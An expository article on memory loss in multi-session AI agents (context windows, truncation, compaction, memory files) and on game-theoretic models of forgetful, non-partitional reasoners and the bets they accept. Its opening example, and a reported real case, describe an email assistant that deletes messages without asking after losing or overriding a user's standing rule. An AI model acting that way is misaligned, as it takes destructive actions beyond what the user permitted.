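# Forgetting, memory limits and inconsistent commitments in agents that retain information across sessions

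## What it means for an agent to remember, forget and commit

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a file system, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Some tasks take days and many separate sessions, and what the agent does in a later session depends on how much information it has from earlier ones. Economists, philosophers and logicians have studied the same dependence in people and idealized reasoners since at least the 1950s. They ask what a forgetful agent knows, which bets it will take, and whether it will later carry out the plans it made earlier.

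In an invented example, a user tells an email assistant on Monday never to delete a message without asking, and it agrees. By Tuesday the conversation has grown too long, and the software replaces it with a summary that covers the folders, the senders and the progress so far but leaves out the rule. On Wednesday the assistant deletes forty old newsletters without asking. The owner of a real inbox that an agent began deleting in February 2026 reported a similar failure.

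The assistant has lost a fact (that the user said something on Monday) and broken a commitment. These are different kinds of damage, and how the forgetting happened matters a good deal.

### How an agent carries text forward

A language model keeps no record of a conversation between calls. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as independent and stateless, so the software around the model has to resend the earlier conversation each time or point to a copy that OpenAI stores. Anything the model "remembers" from an earlier session is text supplied in its current input.

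That text has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, defines the window as everything the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic likens it to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The newer Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the others have 200,000. Instructions, messages, images, tool outputs and tool descriptions all count toward this limit. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, which it calls context rot, so an agent can miss a rule that is still there word for word.

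An agent can also lose a rule simply because the developer didn't send it again. OpenAI lets a developer continue a conversation by giving the identifier of the previous response, which carries over the earlier messages but not the text in a separate "instructions" field. OpenAI presents this as a convenience because it makes instructions easy to swap. But if a developer put "ask before deleting" in that field and sent it only once, the agent would continue with the whole conversation but without the rule.

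The crudest way to handle a history that outgrows the window is truncation, which means dropping text, usually the oldest. Under OpenAI's "auto" setting, the software removes items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits; the default setting returns an error instead. Chat interfaces such as Claude's can work on a similar "first in, first out" basis. *Class RealtimeTruncation*, a page in the documentation of OpenAI's Java library, gives the example of a model with a window of about 32,000 tokens that reserves 4,096 for its answer, leaving room for 28,224 tokens of history. Developers can also have the software remove more than it needs to each time, so that it truncates less often. People tend to give their standing instructions at the start, so those instructions are among the first to be removed.

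Compaction is a gentler method that replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary, from which the agent continues. In the procedure that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, Claude writes the summary, and the developer can keep the last few turns word for word. Anthropic acknowledges that the default summary can drop something a later turn needs, and tells developers to write their own summarization prompt when it does. OpenAI's version returns the summary as an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so a user cannot open it to check whether Monday's rule is still there. What survives can also depend on how the compaction began. Tools that a developer adds partway through a conversation survive OpenAI's automatic compaction, but not compaction that the developer triggers by hand.

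An agent can also keep text outside the window, in a memory store of notes or records that it loads or searches in later sessions. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files that Claude can create, read, edit and delete. At the start of a task, Claude looks through the directory and opens the files that seem relevant. Anthropic recommends the store for anything that must survive summarization, and the tool's standard instruction tells the model to assume its context might be reset at any moment. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect testing software starts compaction by default when the window is 90 per cent full, according to its guide *Compaction*, and first warns a model with a memory tool to save what it needs.

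An agent with a memory store can still lose information. It may never write a note, may overwrite it later, or may save it in a file that it later has no reason to open. The viewing command in Anthropic's design shows only part of a text file longer than 16,000 characters unless the model requests the rest. Anthropic also advises developers to delete files that have gone unopened for a long time, which could remove a rule that is needed only once a year.

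VelvetShark, a maintainer of the open-source agent OpenClaw, advises keeping durable rules in files because instructions typed in conversation do not survive compaction. That claim is too strong, since a summary may include the instruction, but the advice is sound because the user has no guarantee that it will. Some losses are also more serious than others. Anthropic suggests clearing old tool results, such as file contents, when the agent could fetch them again, which would take only a little time. To recover a user's forgotten instruction, the agent would have to ask the user, which it would do only if it suspected that something was missing.

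### States, possibility sets and partitions

That last point, about suspecting that something is missing, can be made precise using the model in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021). The model has a finite set Ω of states. Each state is a complete description of the relevant facts, and exactly one state is true. For each state ω, the possibility set P(ω) contains the states that the agent considers possible when ω is true. The agent knows a proposition at ω if the proposition holds in every state in P(ω).

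Two states are enough to show what can go wrong. Let *a* be the state in which the user has set a rule and *b* the state in which the user has set none. Suppose for the moment that a note of a rule never goes missing. Then in *a* the assistant finds the note and knows where it stands:

P(a) = {a}

In *b* there is no note. An assistant that pays no attention to missing things draws no conclusion from this, and goes on considering both states possible:

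P(b) = {a, b}

It could have done better. Had the state been *a*, there would have been a note; there is no note; so the state is *b*. An agent that reasoned like this would have P(b) = {b}, and would know in either state which one it was in. Geanakoplos states the general requirement as an equation:

P(ω) = {ω′ : P(ω′) = P(ω)}

An agent should consider possible exactly those states that would have left it with the information it has now. At *b*, the only such state is *b* itself, so the set {a, b} is too large.

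An agent that meets this requirement has partitional information. Its possibility sets divide Ω into cells that do not overlap, and the true state always lies in its own cell. The sets {a} and {b} satisfy this condition, but {a} and {a, b} are non-partitional because they overlap without being identical.

Geanakoplos gives several other interpretations of the same pair of sets. A decaying ozone layer might emit gamma rays, which scientists would notice and investigate, while an intact one would emit none, and nobody would think to look for their absence. Or a gambler may take in the news that his horse is winning and block out the news that it is losing. These agents all take information at face value, meaning that they update on the content of a message without asking why they received it or why they did not receive another. A reflective employee might infer something about the boss's mood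 and the state of the widget trade from an order to produce 100 widgets, but the face-value employee learns only that he is to make 100 widgets. In Geanakoplos's model, such an agent updates correctly on the set P(ω) and picks the best action given that set, but is unaware that the set is wrong.

The assistant could infer from the absence of a note that there was no rule only because notes were never lost, and the systems above do lose them. Suppose that users set a rule half the time and that summaries lose one rule in five (both figures are invented). There are now three states: *k*, a rule that the summary kept; *l*, a rule that the summary lost; and *b*, no rule. An assistant that finds no note, and knows how summaries work, can exclude *k* but cannot tell *l* from *b*. Its possibility sets are {k} and {l, b}, which form a partition. The probability that there is a rule is then 0.1 /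 (0.1 + 0.5), or one in six. An assistant that ignores the absence of a note excludes none of the three states, so its probability stays at one in two.

An assistant can also infer too much, by treating the absence of a note as proof that there is no rule. In state *l* its possibility set would then be {b}, which excludes *l*, the true state. This violates nondelusion, the requirement that an agent never rule out the true state. Nondelusion is one of the conditions Geanakoplos uses to classify agents whose information is not partitional. The assistant that deleted the newsletters behaved as though it had made this mistake.

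### Missing inferences and lost information

Everything in the two-state example happened at a single moment, so P(b) came out too large without anyone forgetting anything. Forgetting in the ordinary sense happens over time. The standard concept for its absence is perfect recall, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced into game theory in 1953. An agent with perfect recall never forgets what it knew or did, so its information only becomes finer over time. An assistant that remembers every instruction but forgets that it has already paid an invoice, for example, lacks perfect recall.

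An agent can lose perfect recall while its information stays partitional. Suppose that on Monday the assistant can tell *a* from *b*, and that by Wednesday the software has deleted Monday's conversation regardless of what it contained. On Monday the possibility sets are {a} and {b}. On Wednesday the set is {a, b} in both states, which is a partition with a single cell. The assistant knows less on Wednesday, but it hasn't missed any inference. It finds no note in either state, so it can't use the lack of a note to tell them apart. Uniform forgetting, which doesn't depend on what the lost text said, only makes information coarser.

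*Information Flows and Memory in Games* (Battigalli and Generoso, 2021) describes memory as a map from the history an agent actually observed to the histories consistent with what it recalls. Take an agent that sees three signals, each 0 or 1, and retains only the last. After (0, 0, 1), it considers possible all four three-signal histories that end in 1. Its memory partitions the eight possible histories into two cells of four, and the agent is forgetful but coherent. Another of the paper's agents remembers which signals it received and how many of each, but not their order. Its memory is also a partition, but forgetting the order could lead an assistant into a serious mistake. If a user said "go ahead" once and "stop" once, the assistant would not know which instruction came last.

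"Fuzzy" memory, in which an agent recalls anything sufficiently close to what it saw, is not partitional in general, although Battigalli and Generoso also classify it that way. If an agent confuses whole numbers that differ by at most one, seeing 0 leaves it with the possibilities {0, 1} and seeing 1 leaves it with {0, 1, 2}. These sets overlap without being equal, so fuzzy memory can break the partition, just as neglecting absences does.

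These are the possible combinations in the two-state example with reliable notes. Each pair gives the possibility set at *a*, then the set at *b*.

| The assistant | Monday | Wednesday | Partition on both days? | Knowledge lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything and reasons from missing notes | {a}, {b} | {a}, {b} | Yes | No |
| Forgets Monday whatever it contained | {a}, {b} | {a, b}, {a, b} | Yes | Yes |
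| Never draws a conclusion from a missing note | {a}, {a, b} | {a}, {a, b} | No | No |
| Keeps a record of rules but none of their absence, and ignores missing notes | {a}, {b} | {a}, {a, b} | No, not on Wednesday | Yes |

The assistant in the bottom row is probably the most realistic. It forgets selectively but doesn't take this into account. If it did, it could reason on Wednesday that a rule would have left a record, and it would recover {b}.

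The cause of a gap in an agent's information also matters. Battigalli and Generoso insist on separating the information that reaches an agent from the information it retains, because the two can produce identical possibility sets. A player may not know who moved before him because nobody told him or because he forgot, and his position in the game is the same either way. If an assistant finds no rule on Wednesday, the user may never have set one, the developer may have failed to resend it, or a summary may have dropped it. These are separate faults for whoever has to repair the system, but the assistant may be unable to tell from the text in its window which one occurred.

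### Commitments and what it costs to lose them

A commitment is a plan, a promise or an accepted standing instruction that is meant to bind an agent's later actions. "Ask before deleting" is a standing instruction, a rule that still applies after the conversation moves to other things. Unlike an ordinary remembered fact, a commitment has to be present when the agent acts. The assistant can forget the names of the folders and look them up when it needs them, but if it forgets the rule, nothing in the task of deleting newsletters will prompt it to look for the rule.

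Remembering a rule does not guarantee that an agent will follow it either. The agent may have the full rule in its context and still break it, through carelessness or because it now judges another action better. VelvetShark makes this point about OpenClaw, writing that "prompts aren't enforcement" and recommending permission gates and tool restrictions. A broken commitment is therefore weak evidence of forgetting until someone has checked what text the agent had when it acted.

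Forgetting can cause an expected loss or a guaranteed one. An expected loss is the average loss across possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, the assistant finds no note and puts the chance of a forgotten rule at one in six. Suppose deleting without asking saves the user one minute if there was no rule and causes sixty minutes of recovery work if there was. Going ahead then loses the user a little over nine minutes on average, so the assistant should ask, even though five times in six deleting without asking would have saved the user a minute.

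A guaranteed loss leaves the agent worse off in every state. For example, one bet on the original pair of states pays the agent 1 in *a* and costs it 2 in *b*, while a second bet costs it 2 in *a* and pays it 1 in *b*. Either bet can be reasonable on its own. An agent that gives *a* a probability of 0.8 expects to gain 0.4 from the first, and an agent that gives *a* a probability of 0.25 expects to gain 0.25 from the second. But if an agent gives *a* a probability of 0.8 on Monday and takes the first bet, then gives it 0.25 on Wednesday and takes the second, it loses 1 whichever state is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent when offered but together certain to lose.

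To be sure of a profit, the opponent who offers the bets must be able to count on the agent's opinion falling from 0.8 to 0.25 when *a* is true, not just on the agent being forgetful. In that case the agent wins the earlier bet, and the opponent can recover the money only through the later one. When *b* is true, the opponent profits whether or not the opinion falls, because an agent that still holds its Monday opinion turns down the later bet and loses 2 on the earlier one, whereas it would lose 1 by taking both. But if the opinion falls only when *b* is true, the agent keeps its winnings of 1 when *a* is true, so the opponent risks a loss.

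## An agent that remembers only good news

An agent with partitional information can never do worse on average by knowing more, because it can always act as it would have acted knowing less. As Rubinstein explains in *Modeling Knowledge*, a chapter of *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, a partition puts each state in only one cell, so an agent that picks the best action for each cell has also picked the best plan overall. When possibility sets overlap, the same state can count in favor of an action in several of them, although it can only happen once.

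An assistant that ignores missing notes has overlapping sets. Geanakoplos asked how serious such errors have to be before an agent would be better off knowing less, and gave an exact answer in a 1989 discussion paper, which he published with a few minor corrections in 2021. An agent can ignore all bad news about a single question and still do at least as well on average as if it knew nothing. If it ignores bad news about two questions, it can do worse than if it knew nothing.

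### One report

Rubinstein gives the example of a student who remembers passing an exam but forgets failing it. If G is a pass and B is a fail, her possibility sets are P(G) = {G} and P(B) = {G, B}. The assistant that drew no conclusion from a missing note had the same pair of sets.

Geanakoplos offers a bet to an agent with these sets in his Example 2.3. The two states are equally likely, and the bet pays 1 in the good state and costs 2 in the bad one. In the good state, the agent knows it will win, so it accepts and gains 1. In the bad state, it considers both states equally likely, expects to lose 1/2 and declines. Its average gain is 1/2. An agent with no information always expects to lose 1/2, so it always declines and gets 0.

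The forgetful agent would also do at least as well as an agent with no information under other payoffs. If the bet lost only 1 in the bad state, the forgetful agent would expect to break even after forgetting the bad news and might accept. Its average payoff would then be 0, the same as the uninformed agent's. Whenever it forgets bad news, it is in the same position as the uninformed agent and chooses equally well, and when the news is good, it chooses at least as well.

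These averages count what the agent actually receives in each state:

V = Σ u(f(ω), ω) π(ω)

Here π(ω) is the probability of state ω, f(ω) is the action the agent takes in that state, and u is the payoff. The agent takes P(ω) at face value and picks the best action given it, but must choose the same action in any two states that give it the same possibility set. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, point out that V is calculated from an outside analyst's viewpoint, because the agent does not know its own possibility sets.

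### The three conditions

Geanakoplos separates tolerable errors from harmful ones with three conditions on the possibility sets. The first is nondelusion, which requires that the agent never rule out the true state:

ω ∈ P(ω) for every ω

Knowing that you know requires that whatever the agent knows in one state, it would also know in every state it considers possible:

if ω′ ∈ P(ω), then P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω)

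Suppose the agent knows a proposition at ω, meaning it holds throughout P(ω). If P(ω′) lies inside P(ω), the proposition also holds throughout P(ω′), so the agent knows it at ω′ too.

Nested information requires that any two possibility sets either have nothing in common or fit one inside the other:

P(ω) ∩ P(ω′) = ∅, or P(ω) ⊆ P(ω′), or P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω)

Every partition meets all three conditions. The student's sets {G} and {G, B} also meet them, although they are not a partition. She lacks a property Rubinstein calls the axiom of wisdom, by which an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. After failing, she doesn't know that she passed, but she considers it possible that she passed and knows it, so she doesn't know that she lacks this knowledge.

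### Two reports and a bet

Now suppose that the agent receives two reports, each good or bad. The states are GG, GB, BG and BB, where GB means that the first report was good and the second bad. Geanakoplos describes an agent that remembers anything good and disregards anything bad:

P(GG) = {GG}, P(GB) = {GG, GB}, P(BG) = {GG, BG}, P(BB) = {GG, GB, BG, BB}

After GB, this agent remembers that the first report was good but knows nothing about the second. The agent satisfies nondelusion because the true state is always in its possibility set. It also knows what it knows. After GB it considers GG possible, and in GG it would know more, since {GG} is a subset of {GG, GB}. The same reasoning works after BG, and after BB the possibility set contains every state.

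But the agent's information is not nested. The sets {GG, GB} and {GG, BG} share the state GG, and neither contains the other.

An agent can also end up with these sets without being biased. Suppose an agent knows only what it can prove and has two conjectures to settle. It would have these sets if it could prove each conjecture that was true and concluded nothing from failing to find a proof. An assistant that concludes nothing from a missing note would also have them if its user may or may not have set each of two rules.

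Geanakoplos compares the good-news agent with another agent, whose memory is ordered:

Q(GG) = {GG}, Q(GB) = {GG, GB}, Q(BG) = {GG, GB, BG, BB}, Q(BB) = {BB}

This agent remembers both reports when they match, because the pattern is simple. After GB it remembers that the first report was good, and after BG it remembers nothing. It never rules out the true state. It also knows what it knows, because the only other state it considers possible after GB is GG, where it would know more. Its information is nested, since {GG} lies inside {GG, GB}, {BB} overlaps neither, and all three lie inside the full set.

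A hypothetical bet illustrates the difference. The four states are equally likely. The bet pays 1.5 after GG, costs 1 after GB or BG, and pays nothing after BB. An agent accepts the bet if it expects to gain.

| Reports | Bet pays | Good-news agent | Its result | Ordered-memory agent | Its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 1.5 | expects 1.5, accepts | 1.5 | expects 1.5, accepts | 1.5 |
| GB | −1 | expects 0.25, accepts | −1 | expects 0.25, accepts | −1 |
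| BG | −1 | expects 0.25, accepts | −1 | expects −0.125, declines | 0 |
| BB | 0 | expects −0.125, declines | 0 | expects 0, indifferent | 0 |
| Average | −0.125 | | −0.125 | | 0.125 |

An agent with no information expects to lose 1/8 if it accepts, so it declines and gets 0. The good-news agent loses 1/8 on average, so it would be better off without its memories, even though all of them are true. The ordered-memory agent gains 1/8.

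Both agents mistakenly accept a losing bet after GB because they think the state might be GG. The ordered-memory agent loses 1 after GB and wins 1.5 after GG. The good-news agent makes the same mistake after BG for the same reason, so it uses a single win of 1.5 to justify two losses of 1.

The ordered-memory agent could have done better too. If either agent had decided before the reports came in to accept the bet only if it remembered two good reports, and had kept to that plan, it would have gained 3/8 on average with the same memory. Neither agent would keep to it, because after GB the bet looks favorable. Rubinstein proves that, with a partition, the best plan made in advance always matches the best choices made after the news. The two can differ without one, even for an agent that meets all three conditions.

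### When more information cannot hurt

Geanakoplos's Theorem 1 extends the comparison to every decision an agent might face. Let P satisfy nondelusion, knowing that you know and nestedness, and let C be any partition coarser than P, meaning that P(ω) ⊆ C(ω) in every state. Let f be the choices of an agent that optimizes with information P, and g the choices of one that optimizes with information C. Then:

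Σ u(g(ω), ω) π(ω) ≤ Σ u(f(ω), ω) π(ω)

The better-informed agent does at least as well on average, whatever the actions, payoffs and probabilities. If P violates any of the conditions, the less-informed agent does strictly better for some decision and some coarser partition.

The proof works by induction on the number of states. With only one state there is nothing to know, so the two agents do equally well. For a larger number, Geanakoplos sorts the states into three groups. The group S contains the states in which the agent knows nothing, so that its possibility set is all of Ω. The group Ω₁ is the largest possibility set smaller than Ω, and Ω₂ contains whatever is left. (If the agent knows nothing in any state, every state is in S and the result is immediate.)

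The three conditions keep these groups apart:

- In Ω₁ the agent considers only states in Ω₁ possible, because it knows what it knows.
- In Ω₂ it considers no state in Ω₁ possible. Otherwise its possibility set would overlap Ω₁, and by nestedness one would have to contain the other. The set cannot lie inside Ω₁, because by nondelusion it includes the true state, which is outside. It cannot contain Ω₁ either, because no larger possibility set exists except Ω itself.
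- In Ω₂ it considers no state in S possible. Otherwise, because it knows what it knows, its own possibility set would have to be all of Ω, and the state would belong to S.

Ω₁ and Ω₂ are therefore smaller problems of the same kind. By the induction hypothesis, the agent does at least as well in each as an agent that knows both its cell of C and which group it is in. That agent does at least as well as one that knows only its cell of C. In S, the agent reasons from the whole of Ω. If S is nonempty, C has only one cell, so the agent with information C also reasons from the whole of Ω and the two can choose the same action.

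For the ordered-memory agent, S is {BG}, Ω₁ is {GG, GB} and Ω₂ is {BB}. The sorting fails for the good-news agent. If Ω₁ is {GG, GB}, then BG is left over for Ω₂, but in BG the agent considers GG possible.

The theorem guarantees only that a better-informed agent does no worse on average, so it can still do worse in a single state. After GB, for example, the ordered-memory agent loses 1, while an agent with no information loses nothing.

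The less informed agent in the comparison must also have partitional information, as an agent that knows nothing does. Otherwise, an agent that meets the three conditions can do worse by remembering more. For example, an agent that remembers both reports when they match and nothing when they differ knows less than the ordered-memory agent, because it forgets the first report after GB. It too meets all three conditions without having a partition. Offered the same bet, it accepts after GG, declines after GB and BG, and gains 3/8 on average, compared with 1/8 for the ordered-memory agent.

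### What goes wrong without each condition

Geanakoplos's Example 2.1 violates only nestedness. It has three states, and the agent's sets are:

P(a) = {a, b}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = {b, c}

These are the good-news agent's sets without BB, where *b* corresponds to GG. State *b* has probability 3/7, and *a* and *c* have 2/7 each. A bet pays 1 in *b* and loses 1 in *a* and in *c*. In *a*, the agent gives *b* a probability of 3/5, so it expects to gain 1/5 and accepts. It does the same in *c*, and in *b* it knows it will win. It therefore always accepts and loses 1/7 on average, whereas an agent with no information would decline.

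Someone with an interest in the outcome can produce such sets by telling the truth selectively. Rubinstein imagines a seller offering a bet that pays $3 in the second of three equally likely states and costs $2 in the first and third. A buyer without more information would refuse, so the seller commits to providing "bonus" information. In the first state he will tell the buyer that the third has not occurred, and in the third he will tell him that the first has not. In either losing state, a buyer who takes this information at face value thinks he has an even chance of winning $3 or losing $2. In the winning state, he knows he will win. He therefore always accepts the bet, and loses a third of a dollar on average.

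In Example 2.2 the agent's information is nested, but the agent does not always know what it knows:

P(a) = {a, b, c}, P(b) = {b, c}, P(c) = {a, b, c}

In *b* the agent has ruled out *a* but considers *c* possible, even though in *c* it would not have ruled out *a*. The three states are equally likely, and the bet loses 2 in *a* and *b* and wins 3 in *c*. In *a* and *c* the agent considers all three states possible, so it expects to lose 1/3 and declines, although it would win in *c*. In *b* it sees an even chance of losing 2 or winning 3, so it accepts and loses 2. Its average loss across the three states is 2/3.

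Geanakoplos extends Examples 2.1 and 2.2 to larger problems by assigning zero probability to all but three states. But the payoffs in Example 2.2 do not work for every failure of knowing that you know. If the agent considered only *a* and *c* possible when *c* was true, it would accept in *c* and win 3, which could more than make up for the loss in *b*. Raising the loss in *a* from 2 to 4 fixes this, because the agent then declines in *c* whether or not it considers *b* possible.

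He gives no worked example for nondelusion, but the assistant that treats a missing note as proof that there is no rule can serve as one. Suppose a lost rule and no rule are equally likely, and deleting without asking is worth 1 if there is no rule and −2 if there is one. The assistant deletes in both cases and loses 1/2 on average. An assistant that had no information about which case it was in would ask first and lose nothing.

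### Ordered memory

Geanakoplos's Lemma 2 interprets nestedness in terms of memory. Each state is described by a list of facts, each true or false, in a fixed order, such as from most important to least important or from most recent to oldest. An agent has ordered memory if it always retains only the first *k* facts on the list, where *k* can vary from state to state. It then considers possible every state that agrees with the true one on those *k* facts.

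Sets of this kind are always nested. If two of them share a state, they agree on every fact that both fix, so the set that fixes more facts lies inside the other. Lemma 2 shows the converse, that any agent with nondeluded and nested information can be described as having ordered memory, if necessary after splitting some states into several that have the same payoffs and divide the original probability among them.

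The ordered-memory agent's list is the first report, then the second. The agent retains both after GG or BB, only the first after GB, and neither after BG. No order works for the good-news agent, because it retains only the first report after GB and only the second after BG.

Ordered memory is not enough, because the losing agent in Example 2.2 has it too. Its list can start with "is the state *a*?", followed by "is it *b* or *c*?" The answer to the first question is no in both *b* and *c*, but the agent remembers it in *b* and forgets it in *c*. Geanakoplos explains knowing that you know as a rule that if an agent recalls some reports, it must recall them whenever those reports turn out the same way. This agent breaks the rule, because whether it recalls the first answer depends on the second, which it has lost.

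Dekel and Gul doubt that much real forgetting is so orderly. An agent that always retained the same number of facts would have a partition, so the model departs from partitions only if the number retained depends on what the facts were. They add that if forgetting can depend on every detail of a state, it can produce any possibility sets that satisfy nondelusion. Forgetfulness alone therefore guarantees neither nestedness nor knowing that you know, so anyone applying Theorem 1 has to find out what a particular agent forgets and when.

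### Would an aware agent correct itself?

The good-news agent could easily avoid its losses if it knew that it remembers only good news. Its four possibility sets are all different, so it could work out the true state from what it remembered. If it remembered only a good first report, for example, it would realize that the second had been bad, because it would have remembered a good one. Reasoning this way, it would accept the bet only after GG and gain 3/8 on average. Any agent that knew its own possibility sets could turn them into a partition like this, which raises the question of why the error would last.

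Geanakoplos accepts that an aware agent would correct itself, but he models an unaware one. He thinks most people in an economy resemble Dr. Watson more than Sherlock Holmes, who drew a conclusion from a dog that did nothing in the night. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992) defend the assumption at greater length in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*. They do not find it compelling that people know about their errors but can do nothing about them, and think it more natural that people do not know their own possibility sets. They ask how often newspaper readers imagine how an article would have been written if the facts had been different, even though doing so might reveal more about what happened.

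Dekel and Gul agree that people make mistakes of this kind, but they doubt that the model is a good general account of them. They find almost nothing in the literature to justify an agent that does not know what it knows, yet has a prior probability for every state and updates it by Bayes' rule. They also object to generalizing from a few appealing examples. Jurors are supposed to ignore a defendant's decision not to testify, and a non-partitional model might describe how they reason in court, but it wouldn't follow that they reason like that elsewhere. Dekel and Gul are not persuaded by the agent that knows only what it can prove either, because a mathematician who has not proved a theorem knows that the proof is missing.

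Geanakoplos states in Lemma 1, which bears on this dispute, that one can redescribe any agent with non-partitional information as an agent with a partition and a mistaken prior by including what the agent receives in the description of the state. The ozone example then has four states, since the layer can be decaying or intact, with or without gamma rays. The scientists can tell "rays" from "no rays", so their information about the four states is a partition. If decay is as likely as not, the correct probabilities are 1/2 for decay with rays and 1/2 for an intact layer without them. But scientists who draw no conclusion from the absence of rays act as if decay without rays were as likely as an intact layer without rays, although decay never occurs without rays.

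Hammond (1996), in *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions?*, likewise recovers a modified partition by extending the states to include what the agent knows. In the other direction, Brandenburger and colleagues show that players in a game who act on different priors can also be described as sharing a prior and making errors in processing information.

Dekel and Gul take the redescription to suggest that the non-partitional model of the scientists is at best shorthand for one with a partition and a wrong prior. Geanakoplos concedes that one could restate all his results in terms of wrong priors, but argues that his version explains where such priors come from and makes clear which errors are tolerable. Both descriptions imply the same choices, so we cannot tell from an agent's bets which is right. Geanakoplos's version seems more useful when someone can observe how the agent loses information,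 which is hard with a juror but easier with a software memory.

An agent can also avoid some of these losses without knowing its possibility sets. Geanakoplos observes that an agent that knew its own plan could learn from the action it was about to take. The agent in Example 2.2 accepts the bet only in *b*, so if it found itself about to accept, it could conclude that the state was *b*, where it would lose, and decline. The agent in Example 2.1 accepts in every state, so it would learn nothing this way and would still lose 1/7 on average.

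## Bets between a forgetful agent and an opponent

When the agent in Example 2.1 loses 1/7 on average, whoever bets against it gains 1/7. But nobody has to accept a bet, and a person offered one will usually wonder what the other side knows. If both agents have partitional information, that suspicion is enough to prevent the bet.

### Why agents with partitions do not bet

Aumann proved the first result of this kind in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before any information arrives, and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The probabilities are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

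In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a similar result for trade. Their traders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, have already made every mutually beneficial exchange, and agree on how to interpret new evidence. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a new trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, every trader must be indifferent to it, and strictly risk-averse traders will not trade at all.

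A one-dollar bet between two agents illustrates the reasoning. A number *x* from 1 to 5 carries some information about who will win.

| *x* | Probability of this *x* and a win for the first agent | Probability of this *x* and a win for the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first agent learns only whether *x* is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and the second only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose *x* is 3. Each agent then puts its own chance of winning at 2/3, so two naive agents bet. They still bet if each thinks one step ahead and considers when a naive opponent would accept. The first agent knows that *x* is 3 or 4, and a naive opponent would accept in either case, so the first agent learns nothing from the opponent's acceptance.

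But when *x* is 1, the second agent knows that it will probably lose and refuses. So if the first agent sees {1, 2} and the second accepts, *x* must be 2, and the first agent loses three times in four. The first agent should therefore refuse whenever it sees {1, 2}. By the same reasoning, the second should refuse whenever it sees {4, 5}. The bet can then go ahead only when *x* is 3, where the chances are even, and an agent that is even slightly risk-averse refuses that too.

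The general argument starts from common knowledge that both agents accept the bet. There is then an event that both recognize whenever it occurs and throughout which both accept. The first agent's cells divide this event into separate pieces. The agent expects at least to break even in each piece, so on average it at least breaks even over the whole event, and the same is true of the second agent. Since one agent's gain is the other's loss, both must break even exactly. The argument fails for an agent with overlapping possibility sets, because averaging over those sets counts some states more than once.

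Two assumptions can rule out trade among risk-averse agents with a common prior. One is common knowledge of the agreement. The other, as *Learning and Belief Based Trade* explains, is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best response to the other's. Either assumption is enough for agents with partitions, but Geanakoplos found that for forgetful agents, the two rule out trade under different kinds of errors.

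### Three bets with a forgetful player

In Geanakoplos's examples, two players with the same prior each choose whether to bet, and the bet goes ahead only if both agree. A player who declines gets a tiny payment ε, while a player who offers to bet gets nothing if the opponent declines. The forgetful player takes its information about the state at face value, but it correctly predicts what its opponent will do in each state.

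In Example 4.1, the agent from Example 2.1, with its sets {a, b}, {b} and {b, c}, bets against an opponent who knows nothing about the state. The agent wins 1 from the opponent in *b* (probability 3/7) and loses 1 in *a* and *c* (2/7 each). If both always bet, neither wants to stop, because the agent expects to gain in every state and the opponent correctly expects to gain 1/7. The agent loses 1/7 on average, even though it knows more than the opponent in every state.

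Reasoning like Milgrom and Stokey's agents would not help the forgetful player. The opponent accepts in every state because it can't tell the states apart, so its acceptance carries no information. The forgetful player would have to doubt its own memory instead.

In Example 4.2 the opponent always offers to bet with the forgetful agent from Example 2.2, which declines in *a* and *c* and accepts in *b*, where it loses 2. The opponent has no information about the state, but it gains 2/3 on average and never loses, because the agent accepts only in the state where the opponent wins. The agent understands that the opponent always offers the bet, but not that the agent itself accepts only when it is certain to lose.

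In Example 4.3, the forgetful player has the student's possibility sets, {a} and {a, b}, and faces the bet from Example 2.3. It would accept only in *a*, where it wins 1, so an opponent who always bet would lose 1/2 on average. The opponent therefore doesn't offer the bet. Nobody bets in the only equilibrium, and the forgetful player loses nothing.

Geanakoplos then makes the error more serious by reducing the loss in *b* from 2 to 1/2. Against an opponent who always bets, the forgetful player would now bet in both states, even though it is certain to lose in *b*. But it would still gain 1/4 on average, so an uninformed opponent would not bet.

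An opponent who knew the state could try to do better by offering the bet only in *b*. The forgetful player predicts this and declines, so there is still no bet in equilibrium. In *b* it considers both *a* and *b* possible, but it expects to win nothing in *a*, because there would be no offer, and to lose 1/2 in *b*. This protection depends on the player understanding the opponent. If it wrongly believed that the opponent offered the bet in both states, it would accept in *b* and lose 1/2 every time.

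### How much error each result tolerates

Geanakoplos's Theorem 3 covers all games in which every player can stay out for a fixed average payoff and in which all the players can do at least that well only if they all stay out. A bet in which each player receives ε for declining is one such game, because betting only moves money between the players and means giving up ε. If every player meets the three conditions from the previous section (nondelusion, knowing that you know and nested information), nobody bets in equilibrium. An uninformed player could always decline and receive ε, and by Theorem 1 a player who meets the conditions does at least as well. Each player therefore receives at least ε on average, which is possible only if nobody ever bets. If a player violates any of the conditions, there are payoffs and an opponent with partitional information for which the result fails.

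Galanis (2020) points out that the standard no-trade result implicitly assumes dynamic consistency, which means that a plan that is best before the news arrives remains best afterwards. The ordered-memory agent was not dynamically consistent, because it would not have kept to its best advance plan. Theorem 3 still applies to it, so an agent can be dynamically inconsistent without giving an opponent a way to profit from the inconsistency in equilibrium.

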